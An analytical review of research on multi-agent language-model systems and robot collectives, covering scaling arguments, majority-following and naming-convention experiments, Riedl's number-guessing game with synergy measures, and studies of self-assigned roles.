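The data processing argument concerns how to use a given context, whereas *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), to which Vedder appeals, concerns which research succeeds over decades. Its two premises are that computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and that building human understanding into a program helps at first but later hinders progress. Sutton's examples are chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997; Go, some twenty years later; speech recognition; and computer vision. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

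One can object that the examples favour the lesson because chess and Go have exact rules, so a program with more computing power can generate more experience by playing. A robot can do this only to the extent that its simulator resembles the world, and cheaper processors do not supply real examples of tasks such as folding laundry. The lesson may well hold for robots too, but this requires the further assumption that simulation or recordings will supply enough experience.

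Sutton's essay mentions "multiple agents" in a passage about how a mind represents the world, including the other agents in it, not how many agents to run. The essay lists them among the things for which researchers should stop looking for simple built-in concepts, which is easy to misread as opposition to multi-agent systems. The passage does count against MetaGPT, whose designers copied the job titles of a human firm. A group that worked out its own division of labour would be closer to what Sutton wants. Sutton also praises self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. A self-organising collective could therefore count as a general method in Sutton's sense, if it kept improving as its computing power grew.

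### Prorok's case for robot collectives

In *Extending robot minds through collective learning*, Prorok (2025) calls the trend towards huge general-purpose robot models unsustainable. She proposes a "mixture-of-robots", in which varied specialists learn and work together. Her premises are that scaling a single model costs too much, that large models need too much memory and run too slowly for robots, and that robots can learn some skills only from each other. The University of Cambridge (2025), where she is a professor, published an account of the article with long quotations.

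On cost, Prorok writes that model size and data "scale exponentially in relation to model performance". Suppose that error falls as the amount of data to the power −0.1:

error = *k* × data^(−0.1)

To halve the error, a developer then needs 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data, and to quarter it, about a million times as much. Even a 10% reduction takes nearly three times the data. Mathematically, this is a power law, since the data required grows as the tenth power of 1/error. A truly exponential requirement would eventually outgrow any power law. Prorok's word "exponential" is correct if every halving of the error counts as an equal unit of progress, because each one multiplies the data required by about 1,000. With an exponent of −0.3, halving the error would take only about ten times the data.

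Falling prices would ease the problem for computing power. If the price halved every two years, then in 20 years about a thousand times as much computing power would cost what today's amount costs now. Cheaper computing would help less with the shortage of robot data.

The premise is roughly right, but it supports collectives only if they need less data and computation than a single model, and the specialists in a collective have to learn from data too. Suppose ten specialists share a fixed amount of data equally. If the same law applied to each and their tasks were no easier than the general one, their error would be 26% higher than that of one model trained on everything. Specialisation helps only if the narrower tasks are easy enough to more than offset this increase. They may be, since a robot that only opens doors has less to learn. But a general model can apply what it learns in one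 task to another, and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 did about as well as the company's earlier specialists. To settle the question, researchers would have to plot the performance of collectives and single models against total data and computation. Without that comparison, Prorok's argument about resources doesn't support choosing collectives over single models.

### Could gains grow faster than the group?

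A superlinear gain, in which doubling the number of agents more than doubles what they achieve, would be a strong answer to the cost problem. The best formal support is a theorem by Tang and colleagues that Anchan and Sen analyse. A task has *d* steps, and one agent gets each step right with probability *σ*. In the group, *N* agents attempt every step independently. If at least one of them is right, a selector picks the correct answer with probability *r*. The chances of completing the whole task are

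single agent: *σ*^*d*

group: [*r*(1 − (1 − *σ*)^*N*)]^*d*

For *σ* = 0.9 and 100 steps, a single agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while a group of three with a perfect selector succeeds about 90% of the time. Tripling the number of agents multiplies the success rate by 34,000, and this ratio grows with the length of the task.

This figure depends on three generous assumptions. The first is that the group gets three times as many calls as a single agent. A single agent that tried each step three times and used the same selector would do equally well, so the gain comes from retrying and checking and does not require the agents to interact.

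The theorem assumes a perfect selector. If the selector picks the correct answer only 90% of the time, the group does slightly worse than one agent alone. The theorem also assumes that the agents make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. Suppose that half of each agent's failures come from a shared blind spot that makes every copy fail on the same step. Then at least 5% of steps will fail however many copies there are, and no group can complete all 100 steps more than 0.6% of the time.

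Long tasks can nonetheless benefit greatly from the use of many agents. Anchan and Sen cite Meyerson and colleagues, who completed a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each move to fresh agents and having them vote. The designers had divided the task into single moves in advance, so the structure was assigned rather than self-organised, but no single continuous run has come close to this reliability.

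Superlinear gains in speed or computation look much less likely. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' simulation result implies that a group cannot reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, and that *w* agents cannot finish more than about *w* times faster than one. The proof assumes that the single agent can keep everything in one context. A group can beat this limit if the material does not fit or makes the agent less reliable, but this is again the problem of long contexts, which a single model can often ease by keeping good notes.

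### Memory, speed and social learning

Prorok's other premises, which depend less on scaling laws, concern memory and speed. Large models can take up hundreds of gigabytes of working memory, so they run on computers outside the robot, and they respond too slowly for control loops that need many decisions per second. This is true of many current systems, though GPT-6 Astra's 40 seconds per call in the walking-robot run was an extreme case. A network with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, and ten robots could hold the same total with 10 billion parameters each.

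However, a single robot with a large model for planning and a small, fast one for movement would solve the same problem. The premise is a good argument for small local controllers, which can belong to a collective or to a single robot.

The premise about social learning is harder to dismiss. A robot cannot learn to hand over a tray if nobody is there to take it. Prorok adds that specialists who train together would learn their own limits and when to call on others. Interaction can also teach a model a great deal without any outside data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which started from the rules of a board game and became superhuman by playing itself. By classical measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because the game's rules and the training method can be described briefly. The paper proposes measuring the structure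 that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and by this measure computation creates new information.

AlphaZero also illustrates the reply, because it learned by playing against itself and the resulting skill ended up in one network, as AdA's cooperative skill did. A robot may need others in training without depending on them afterwards, and those others need not be specialists of different kinds. Prorok's argument supports a mixture of robots only if the skill, once learned, cannot be copied into a single model. That seems unlikely for handing over a tray. It is more plausible for teams whose members have different bodies, because part of what they learn is how their particular partners move.

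Prorok also appeals to nature, where specialised parts cooperate to produce something more capable. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) develop the biological case in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. A single cell regulates conditions within a few thousandths of a millimetre of itself, but cells that share electrical signals can pursue much larger goals, such as regrowing an axolotl's lost limb. They also cite the newt's kidney tubule, which normally has eight to ten cells around its circumference. When researchers made the cells larger by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells built the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around to form the tube.

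This system reaches its goal by whatever means it has, which is close to what Wang and Liu call resilience. But the example supports single systems as well as collectives, because the one giant cell also reached the goal. Cells in a body also exchange signals constantly and at close range, which makes them at least as similar to the units inside one neural network as to a team of robots on a radio link. Biology shows that collectives can be intelligent, but not where engineers should divide a machine into separate agents.

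### Simplicity and partial views

Wang and Liu prefer repeated modules because of Occam's razor. Simpler models often generalise better because they are less likely to fit the noise in their training data, and modules that share parameters are simpler than a monolithic network.

The first step is true of classical statistics but uncertain for modern networks, which often generalise well despite having enough parameters to fit their data perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys the proposed explanations. In most of them, training somehow favours simple solutions among the many that fit, but nobody has proved that this kind of simplicity leads to good generalisation. Larger networks may even generalise better. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests that they have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize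 Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues derive limits on how much worse a language model can do on new text than on its training text. These limits tighten as models get larger, provided the training data grows with the number of parameters.

The second step also has a problem, because single models can repeat modules too. A Transformer applies the same parameters at every position in its input. If Wang and Liu's agents all run copies of one large network, the group has as many distinct parameters as a single copy. Simplicity is a reason to reuse parameters, but single models and collectives both do that.

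Wang and Liu's other argument is based on partial observation. An agent that cannot see everything relevant to its task cannot be expected to get it right immediately, however well it was trained, so it has to adapt as it goes. The problem is worse in a collective, because each member sees only a small part of the surroundings and relies on messages for the rest. Wang and Liu therefore argue that a collective must be adaptive as well as generalist.

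That is a good reason to make a collective adaptive, but not to choose a collective over a single controller. Their formal framework divides the group's total observation among its members, so a single controller that received all the parts would have all the information the group has. Tran and Kiela's theorem applies in this situation.

Older work on planning shows how much harder control can become when it is divided among agents. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) shows that finding the best joint plan for two or more agents with separate partial views is complete for NEXP, a class whose hardest problems have no efficient solution. If the agents can communicate freely, the problem falls into PSPACE, which computer scientists believe to be easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) finds that allowing messages that carry a penalty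 does not change the difficulty of the problem classes it studies. These results concern perfect plans in the worst case, and a team of robots can be useful with a mediocre plan. Still, separate views make planning harder, so a designer should accept them only when distance, delay or the risk of failure makes it impractical to combine all the observations.

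## Experiments with simple group games

When a team of agents defeats a Minecraft dragon, the team's organisation may come from the game, the instructions or the model's training. Researchers can rule out more of these explanations with very simple games, in which the agents make a choice that has no right answer or solve a puzzle that requires no knowledge. Nobody assigns roles, so any organisation that appears during play probably comes from the agents' influence on one another. Language models reach agreement easily in such games, but they have more trouble with a guessing game that a group can usually win only if its members behave differently from one another.

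### Two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested the simplest form of agreement in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published the final version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, in August 2026. At the start, half of the group supports one option and half supports the other. A program draws one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents and the option each supports. The agent replies with the option it will now support, and the program draws again. All agents in a group run on the same model and have no memory of earlier steps, no reward and no instruction to agree.

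Most models are strongly biased towards "yes" over "no", whatever the others choose. De Marzo and colleagues therefore named the options k and z, and kept swapping the letters at random to cancel any remaining bias. This rules out a bias towards one letter as the reason a group becomes unanimous, whereas in the household example the training data could explain why B always ends up cooking.

In groups of 50, each agent chose about ten times. Groups of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time.

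To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. Let *m* be the number of supporters of the first option minus the number of supporters of the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 at a tie, and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option roughly follows the curve

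*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs between models. An agent with a *β* of 0 chooses either option with equal probability, and one with a very large *β* always joins the majority.

Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, so *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 2, the next agent chooses k with a probability of ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or 69%. Only 60% of agents already support k, so on average the majority grows. At 40 against 10, the probability is 92%, compared with a current share of 80%, so the majority tends to grow further. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent would choose k only 55% of the time at 30 against 20, so the majority would tend to shrink towards a tie. A small majority tends to grow only if the majority force, *β*, is above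 1.

Physicists have long used the same formula for magnets. In the Curie-Weiss model, each atom in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others, while heat disturbs the alignment. A strong majority force corresponds to a low temperature, at which the atoms line up and the iron becomes magnetic. The analogy lets researchers predict, from a single measured number, whether a group will agree and how long it will take, but it does not explain why a language model follows the majority.

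This experiment meets most of the conditions for self-organisation. The group starts without a majority, nobody leads it, and order develops as the members influence one another. But the program that runs the game helps organise the group by collecting everyone's choice and showing each agent the complete list. Robots in a building with poor reception would not have such a list.

### The size at which agreement fails

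A majority force above 1 produces a stable majority but not necessarily unanimity. With a force of 2, about 2% of the agents support the minority option at any time, even after the group has settled. In a group of 50, that is one agent, and chance soon produces a moment when there is none. In a group of 1,000, it is about 20 agents, and a moment without any dissenter is so rare that nobody could wait for it. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group reaches unanimity quickly only if

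*β* > ½ ln *N*

where *N* is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. The required force is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most of the models they tested, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. Each model therefore had a critical size at which its majority force fell to the level of the rising requirement. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In another simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree into its two camps. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

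The critical size seems to depend on how strongly a model follows a majority of "friends", as the prompt calls the other agents, and not on how well it counts. To test whether weaker models lose count in a long list, De Marzo and colleagues showed the models a sequence of letters and asked which letter was more frequent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents couldn't agree even in a small group, was right 80% of the time for nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo.

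The critical size increased roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. However, this trend is based on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024, which differed in much more than ability. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Two of five versions gave a very different curve for Llama 3 70B, and one caused a smaller change in the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

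Later work casts doubt on a general limit. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found that the majority force in three newer models stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. If a model's force stayed at 4, for example, groups of up to about 3,000 agents could become unanimous, and a slowly rising force would allow much larger groups to do so. The falling force may therefore have been a weakness of older models.

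The "human scale" in the title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. The first study uses a value of 200, so the best models appear to coordinate in groups at least five times as large. But the agents did not have to maintain relationships. They only had to settle on one of two letters after seeing a full list of votes. People might also manage that in groups of thousands, but De Marzo and colleagues did not test people. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* is similarly cautious, because people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, which the experiment left out.

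### Majorities that are hard to leave

Following the majority is a problem only when one option is better than the other. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, who asked models to compare the lengths of lines, among other visual tasks. The models were always right when they answered alone. When they were told in the prompt that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, and did so more often if the group was described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

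The 2026 study of conformity applied the voting game to 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment, using nine models. Models have preferences on such questions, so De Marzo and colleagues added a bias *h* to the curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The bias works like a number of extra votes for one side. When a large majority starts on the other side, the result depends on whether the bias or the majority is stronger. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started from a tie. When 45 of the 50 started on the other side, nearly every run ended there. For renewable energy against fossil fuels, the model's bias was strong enough to prevail from any starting point.

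Temporary pressure could have lasting effects. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then removed them after the group had changed sides. The group did not change back. No agent remembered the pressure, but each could still see the majority it had created. On the energy question, even 225 agents with a fixed position had no lasting effect.

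De Wolf and Holvoet's definition of self-organisation requires a system to adapt to change as well as maintain its structure. A strong majority force helps a group maintain its structure but can hinder adaptation, because the group may keep to a choice after the reason for it has gone. Wang and Liu's adaptive collective would have to notice when the majority is wrong, which the voting game doesn't test.

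### Conventions from chance meetings

In the naming game, a program repeatedly draws two agents, and each chooses a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what its partner chose, and remembers its last five meetings. No agent sees the whole group, and the instructions mention neither a larger group nor a common goal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had found that groups of language-model agents can settle on a shared word in this way, and that a group may systematically favour one word even though its members start out neutral.

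Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, investigated how this depends on group size. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words. Calling a model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups. But with two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded in tables how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, and simulated the groups from them. They checked the simulations against direct runs of the models, and the results matched closely.

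They compared an agent's very first choice, before it has met anyone, with the word on which the whole group settled. In groups of 24, the relation between the two took three forms:

- Amplification: the agents slightly preferred a word at first, and the group chose it much more often than they did. This happened with "American" and "Mexican", where the favoured word was "Mexican".
- Creation: the agents had no initial preference, but the group did. With "White" and "African", groups tended to settle on "African".
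- Reversal: the group settled on the word that its members initially liked less. Llama agents first preferred "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more they tended to agree on "gay".

Groups running on different models did not always settle on the same word. All four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups running on Phi and Qwen settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

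Larger groups were more predictable. Among groups of GPT-4o agents that agreed on either "White" or "African", the share that chose "African" was 59.9% with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% (to three significant figures) with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

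Chance explains much of this pattern. Suppose that agents with mixed experiences choose "African" 52% of the time. In a group of three, a few lucky matches early on can lead the group to settle on either word. In a group of 1,000, the luck in different meetings cancels out, and the small preference has time to add up. Flint and colleagues confirmed the general idea with equations for an infinitely large group, which correctly predicted the word large groups would settle on.

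Their results seem to conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, whose large groups found it harder to agree. The difference may arise because Flint and colleagues' agents see only their recent partners and earn points for matching them. In the naming game, too, Llama groups above a certain size often remained divided between "old" and "young", and between "less" and "more".

The study is good evidence that a group can develop a convention without a leader and without any member seeing the whole group. The pattern is also emergent, because the reward depends only on pairs. But the result is less mysterious than the word "reversal" suggests. The individual preference refers only to the model's first choice, while the table contains its responses to all 1,365 memories. An experimenter with this table can work out the group's behaviour without running a group of language models. Such a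 group therefore behaves differently from one agent answering once, but careful tests of one model can predict what it will do.

All members of a group also ran on the same model, and any two of them could meet. Real groups are likely to mix models and have more limited contact between members, and Flint and colleagues leave both conditions for later work. They did test a version in which agents exchanged short explanations of their choices, and larger groups again showed stronger preferences.

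### A game that identical players lose

Agents can also organise themselves by dividing labour, which requires them to do different things. Riedl (2025) studied this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a game that psychologists developed for people. In each round, every agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot exchange messages and do not know the group's size or one another's numbers. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

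Suppose ten agents must name whole numbers that add up to 87. The obvious method is to keep halving the remaining range. If all ten do this, they first name 25 each, for a sum of 250, which is too high. They then name 12 (sum 120, too high), 6 (sum 60, too low), 9 (sum 90, too high) and 8 (sum 80, too low), after which no whole number remains. Ten equal numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents will alternate between too high and too low forever. They can succeed if seven name 9 and three name 8, but nobody tells them which agents should name which number.

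In preliminary tests, Riedl ran 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with 3 to 15 members. Each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Making the model's replies more random raised the odds, which makes sense because the main obstacle in the game is agents behaving identically. The main experiment used groups of ten, because these seemed to have the most difficulty.

### Measuring what the members know only together

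Riedl asked whether such a group is more than a collection of separate players. Riedl's measure is based on synergy, the information about an outcome that the group carries jointly and no member carries alone. In the simplest example, two agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same (the XOR rule). Knowing only one of the bits doesn't help predict the outcome, because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two together determine the outcome completely, so all the information about it, exactly one bit, is synergy.

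In the guessing game, the outcome is the group's error in the next round. Let *V* be the current error, meaning the sum minus the target, and *V*′ the error in the next round. Let *X*ₖ be the amount by which agent *k*'s number differs from an equal share of the target. Riedl's criterion is

*S* = *I*(*V*;*V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁;*V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ;*V*′)]

The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The bracket adds up how well each member's number predicts that next error. In the XOR example, if the same outcome carried over to the next round, the first term would be 1 bit and the bracket 0, so *S* would be 1. If two agents always made the same choice, and either choice alone predicted the next result perfectly, the first term would be 1 and the bracket 2, so *S* would be −1. A positive value is a sign of synergy, but a negative one does not rule it out,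 because the formula subtracts shared information more than once.

A positive *S* may also have a simpler cause. The agents all react to the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", which depends on *V*. If their numbers also vary at random, the sum can predict the next round much better than the individual numbers do, even if no agent has taken on a role. Riedl could not distinguish this from a real division of labour using *S* alone, and so needed further tests.

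### Three sets of instructions

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and the advice to halve the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, a short description of an invented person with a job and a personality. In the third, agents had personas and were instructed to consider what the others might guess and which roles they might be playing, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

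Groups without personas showed signs of synergy but little coordination. Their members differed mainly by chance, and the groups kept swinging between guessing too high and too low. Personas made the differences more stable, so that some agents consistently guessed higher than others. It did not matter which personas a group contained, so they seem to have helped only by giving otherwise identical agents a way to differ.

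The agents that also thought about the others differed most from one another, and their behaviour was better aligned with the group's goal. Riedl measured this alignment by how well the numbers of three agents together predicted the next error. The result was clearly positive when agents thought about the others, but indistinguishable from zero after correction in the plain and persona conditions. One agent explained that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely" if others guessed higher. But three agents' numbers predicted the error no better than those of the best two among them, so the coordination was fairly simple.

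Several controls addressed other explanations:

- Riedl shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which breaks any link between an agent and a role.
- A second shuffle rearranged the rounds, which breaks the link between one round and the next.
- Simulated players that mechanically halved the range provided a baseline without coordination.
- Some analyses used only the first 10 or 15 rounds, because successful groups stop early and so leave less data.

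Synergy remained in most of these tests, but which conditions showed it depended on the method. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% threshold for the criterion above, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from combining all the groups. In the strictest version, which sorted the guesses into three levels and subtracted the behaviour of the mechanical players, only the third condition passed. When Riedl kept the three levels but subtracted a simple time trend instead, that condition failed and the other two passed. The mechanical players are also an imperfect baseline because they lack the random variation of a language model. It seems safe to conclude that the instructions changed how the agents coordinated, but the amount of synergy is much less certain.

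More coordination did not mean more success. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models, with these success rates:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
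| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped in every case, but the additional instruction helped only Llama 70B, and only slightly. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned endlessly about what the other agents might do, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

In the GPT-4.1 data, Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several members share) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as a sign that agents must both differ from one another and work towards the same goal. That is plausible, but the statistical link is modest, and the estimated improvement from the third set of instructions through increased synergy narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

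The third condition is also a borderline case of self-organisation. Riedl did not say who should guess high or low, so the agents had to work that out from the shared feedback, but the instructions told them that roles might exist and that they should complement one another. In the household example, this would be like telling the three agents to divide the chores without saying how. Experiments in which agents choose their own roles on real tasks can show whether agents need such a hint.

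### Populations that gather in one place

If groups need differences among their members, it matters whether they can keep them. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, July 2026) reports a negative result on this question. Qian expected that chance would keep the members of a population somewhat spread out, and that the population would then respond gradually to changes in its incentives. Qian made these predictions and the rules for judging them public before the runs began.

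Twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One payment was highest at position 12 and fell on both sides. A separate bonus was available only at position 0, which stood for the behaviour a regulator might want. Agents also earned a reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Each agent saw the positions under its own random labels, so a shared preference for a label could not lead them to the same position.

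Qian tried nine combinations of payments, with eight runs each. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs. Qian measured their spread by the variance of their positions, which would be 21.25 if they were scattered evenly. Testing the prediction required a variance of at least 5.31. The highest in any run was 4.85, and the median was 0.00, so in a typical run practically all the agents chose the same position.

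The agents responded abruptly to incentives. When the bonus at position 0 was 18 and the payment at position 12 was 8.4, every agent in all eight runs went to position 0. When the bonus was 6, seven runs ended at or near position 12 and one ended near position 0, under identical conditions. In further runs, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not bring the population to position 0, but lowering the payment at position 12 from 8.4 to 2.4 brought every agent to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian had planned these further runs in advance, but the planned test was formally inconclusive, so this contrast is only exploratory evidence.

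This collapse is less surprising given that the rules rewarded agents for gathering and never for spreading out. A single agent that read the payments would also go to the most profitable position, so the gathering does not by itself show that the agents influenced one another. The runs that settled slightly off the peak are better evidence of influence. With a peak payment of 8.4, position 13 paid 0.7 less than position 12, but an agent that moved to position 12 alone would have lost a bonus of 1 for staying with its neighbours. The group therefore stayed at a position that no member would have chosen by itself.

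Qian's result therefore counts against the idea that random variation is enough to keep a population of capable agents diverse, but it doesn't show that such agents can't divide up a landscape when given an incentive. An obvious next test would be to lower the payoff for crowded positions, as happens in a market when too many shops sell the same thing. The main experiment also used only one model. In earlier attempts with a much smaller model, the agents either responded too weakly to measure or remained scattered, apparently because they couldn't interpret the payoffs.

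### One agent in the same games

None of these games shows that a group can do useful work better than one agent. In the voting and naming games, the options are equally good by design, and a single agent could pick one immediately. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following "says nothing about division of labor". Majority-following may still be a good model of some behaviour on agent social networks, where agents can see what is already popular.

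Riedl's game is difficult only because ten agents share control of the sum. An agent that could set the sum directly would need at most nine guesses if it halved the range of 501 possibilities (0 to 500) each time. Riedl says the experiment was not meant to show an advantage over a single agent. A group can have high synergy and still do worse than one agent with full control.

A second experiment by Qian makes the same point with the XOR example. One signal was a random coin toss, and the other indicated whether the hidden bit differed from that toss. When the model received only one signal, it correctly reported that it had gained no information. Multiplying the probabilities from two of these reports also gave no information. But when Qian gave both signals to a single instance of the model, it recovered about 90% of the available information. As with the two robots' cameras, the gain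 came from combining the information and did not require a second agent.

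## Experiments in which agents choose their own roles

In the guessing game, Riedl's agents coordinated more closely when their instructions mentioned that they might be playing different roles. Several later experiments gave agents a longer task, or a simulated world, and left them to work out who does what. Most of these experiments produced some division of labour. It is harder to tell whether it helped, because the groups often differed from their baselines in other ways.

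### Four ways of organising the same group

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising a group in more than 20,000 task runs. One of the harder tasks was to plan an organisation's move to a stricter security system. The four main protocols differ in who chooses the roles and in what each agent can see before it starts:

- Coordinator: One agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work at the same time, so each sees its assignment but not what the rest are writing.
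- Sequential: The agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished contributions of all the agents before it, then picks a role or sits out. If the first two have covered the network and the legal rules, the third might turn to staff training.
- Broadcast: All agents announce at once which role they intend to take. They then read the announcements, make their final choice and do the work.
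- Shared: All agents choose at once, and see only a record of the roles that agents took in earlier tasks. Several may pick the same role without knowing it.

A separate language model graded each result for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on the harder tasks, Sequential groups averaged 0.724, Coordinator groups 0.640, Broadcast groups 0.510 and Shared groups 0.503. Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, the most autonomous protocol. In a later test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767, a gap of 14%. The gap was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and with GLM-5.

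Dochkina explains the result by arguing that finished work is the best guide to what is still missing, because intentions may change, old roles may not suit the new task, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement. This is plausible, but it attributes the result to what the agents could see rather than to their freedom to choose roles. The Sequential agents could choose their own roles and read one another's work, while the Coordinator's agents could do neither. Separating the two effects would require a group with assigned roles whose members work in order and read what came before, roughly as in MetaGPT. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the 14% comes from self-chosen roles.

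The pilot also provides evidence against complete autonomy. In Sequential groups, the designer still fixes the order of work. The two protocols with neither a fixed order nor a coordinator scored lowest, and Coordinator groups scored about a quarter higher than either of them.

Reading everyone else's work also uses many tokens. Dochkina's efficiency figures for DeepSeek imply that a Sequential group used about 47,000 tokens per task and a Coordinator group about 28,000, so the 12% improvement required roughly two-thirds more tokens. A language-model judge may also prefer long answers, as Dochkina acknowledges, and agents that add to one another's work in turn may well produce longer ones.

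### Do weaker models need fixed roles?

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of free choice. Groups of eight agents had either fixed roles or roles they chose themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free choice (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only models capable enough to judge their own competence, reason in several steps and follow the protocol precisely.

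Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and GLM-5 is an awkward example of a weak model. It was among the models that gained about 12% from the Sequential protocol, where agents also choose their roles, so it may have had trouble only with choosing roles blindly. GLM-5 agents also sat out only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude, which doesn't fit Dochkina's claim that models below the threshold sit out too often.

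Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2026), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, found almost the opposite pattern. Their agents first answer a question separately and estimate how much each answer contributes. The system then builds a network in which the agents with the most useful answers pass information to the others. This produced significant gains with weak models, for which earlier methods had failed. The method organises communication between agents rather than their roles, so the result doesn't directly contradict Dochkina's. But it suggests that weak models can benefit from a flexible structure if the procedure requires little judgement from them.

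### Two hundred and fifty-six agents, nearly half of them idle

Dochkina also reports that self-organising groups can grow without losing quality. Groups of 64 GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 0.964 and groups of 256 scored 0.967, a difference that chance could easily explain. Scores also changed little in an earlier series with fixed roles, from 0.954 with 8 agents to 0.949 with 64.

These scores are close to the maximum of 1 because the runs with 64 to 256 agents used only the easiest tasks, so even a much better group could hardly have scored higher. The hardest tasks, in which stakeholders have conflicting interests, would have been a better test of size, since groups of 32 and 64 agents averaged only 0.614 on them. Quadrupling the group from 64 to 256 agents also multiplied the cost by 4.6.

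The smallest group had four agents, so the study has no single-agent baseline. One would expect a flat curve if the agents shared the work perfectly, but also if one agent could have done nearly all of it. Dochkina advises investing in better models rather than more agents.

In a group of 256 agents, about 45% chose to sit out without being told to. This was sensible, but it also suggests that the group was much larger than the task required. Even an idle agent uses compute, because a model has to process the task before it can decline to take part.

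Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, and agents rarely kept a role from one task to the next. Dochkina argues that changing roles suits language models because they can switch specialisation instantly, whereas a person would need retraining. However, the number of names overstates the variety of roles, since a "security analyst" and a "security reviewer" may do the same work. Each division of labour also lasts for only one task, whereas De Wolf and Holvoet require a self-organising system to maintain its structure.

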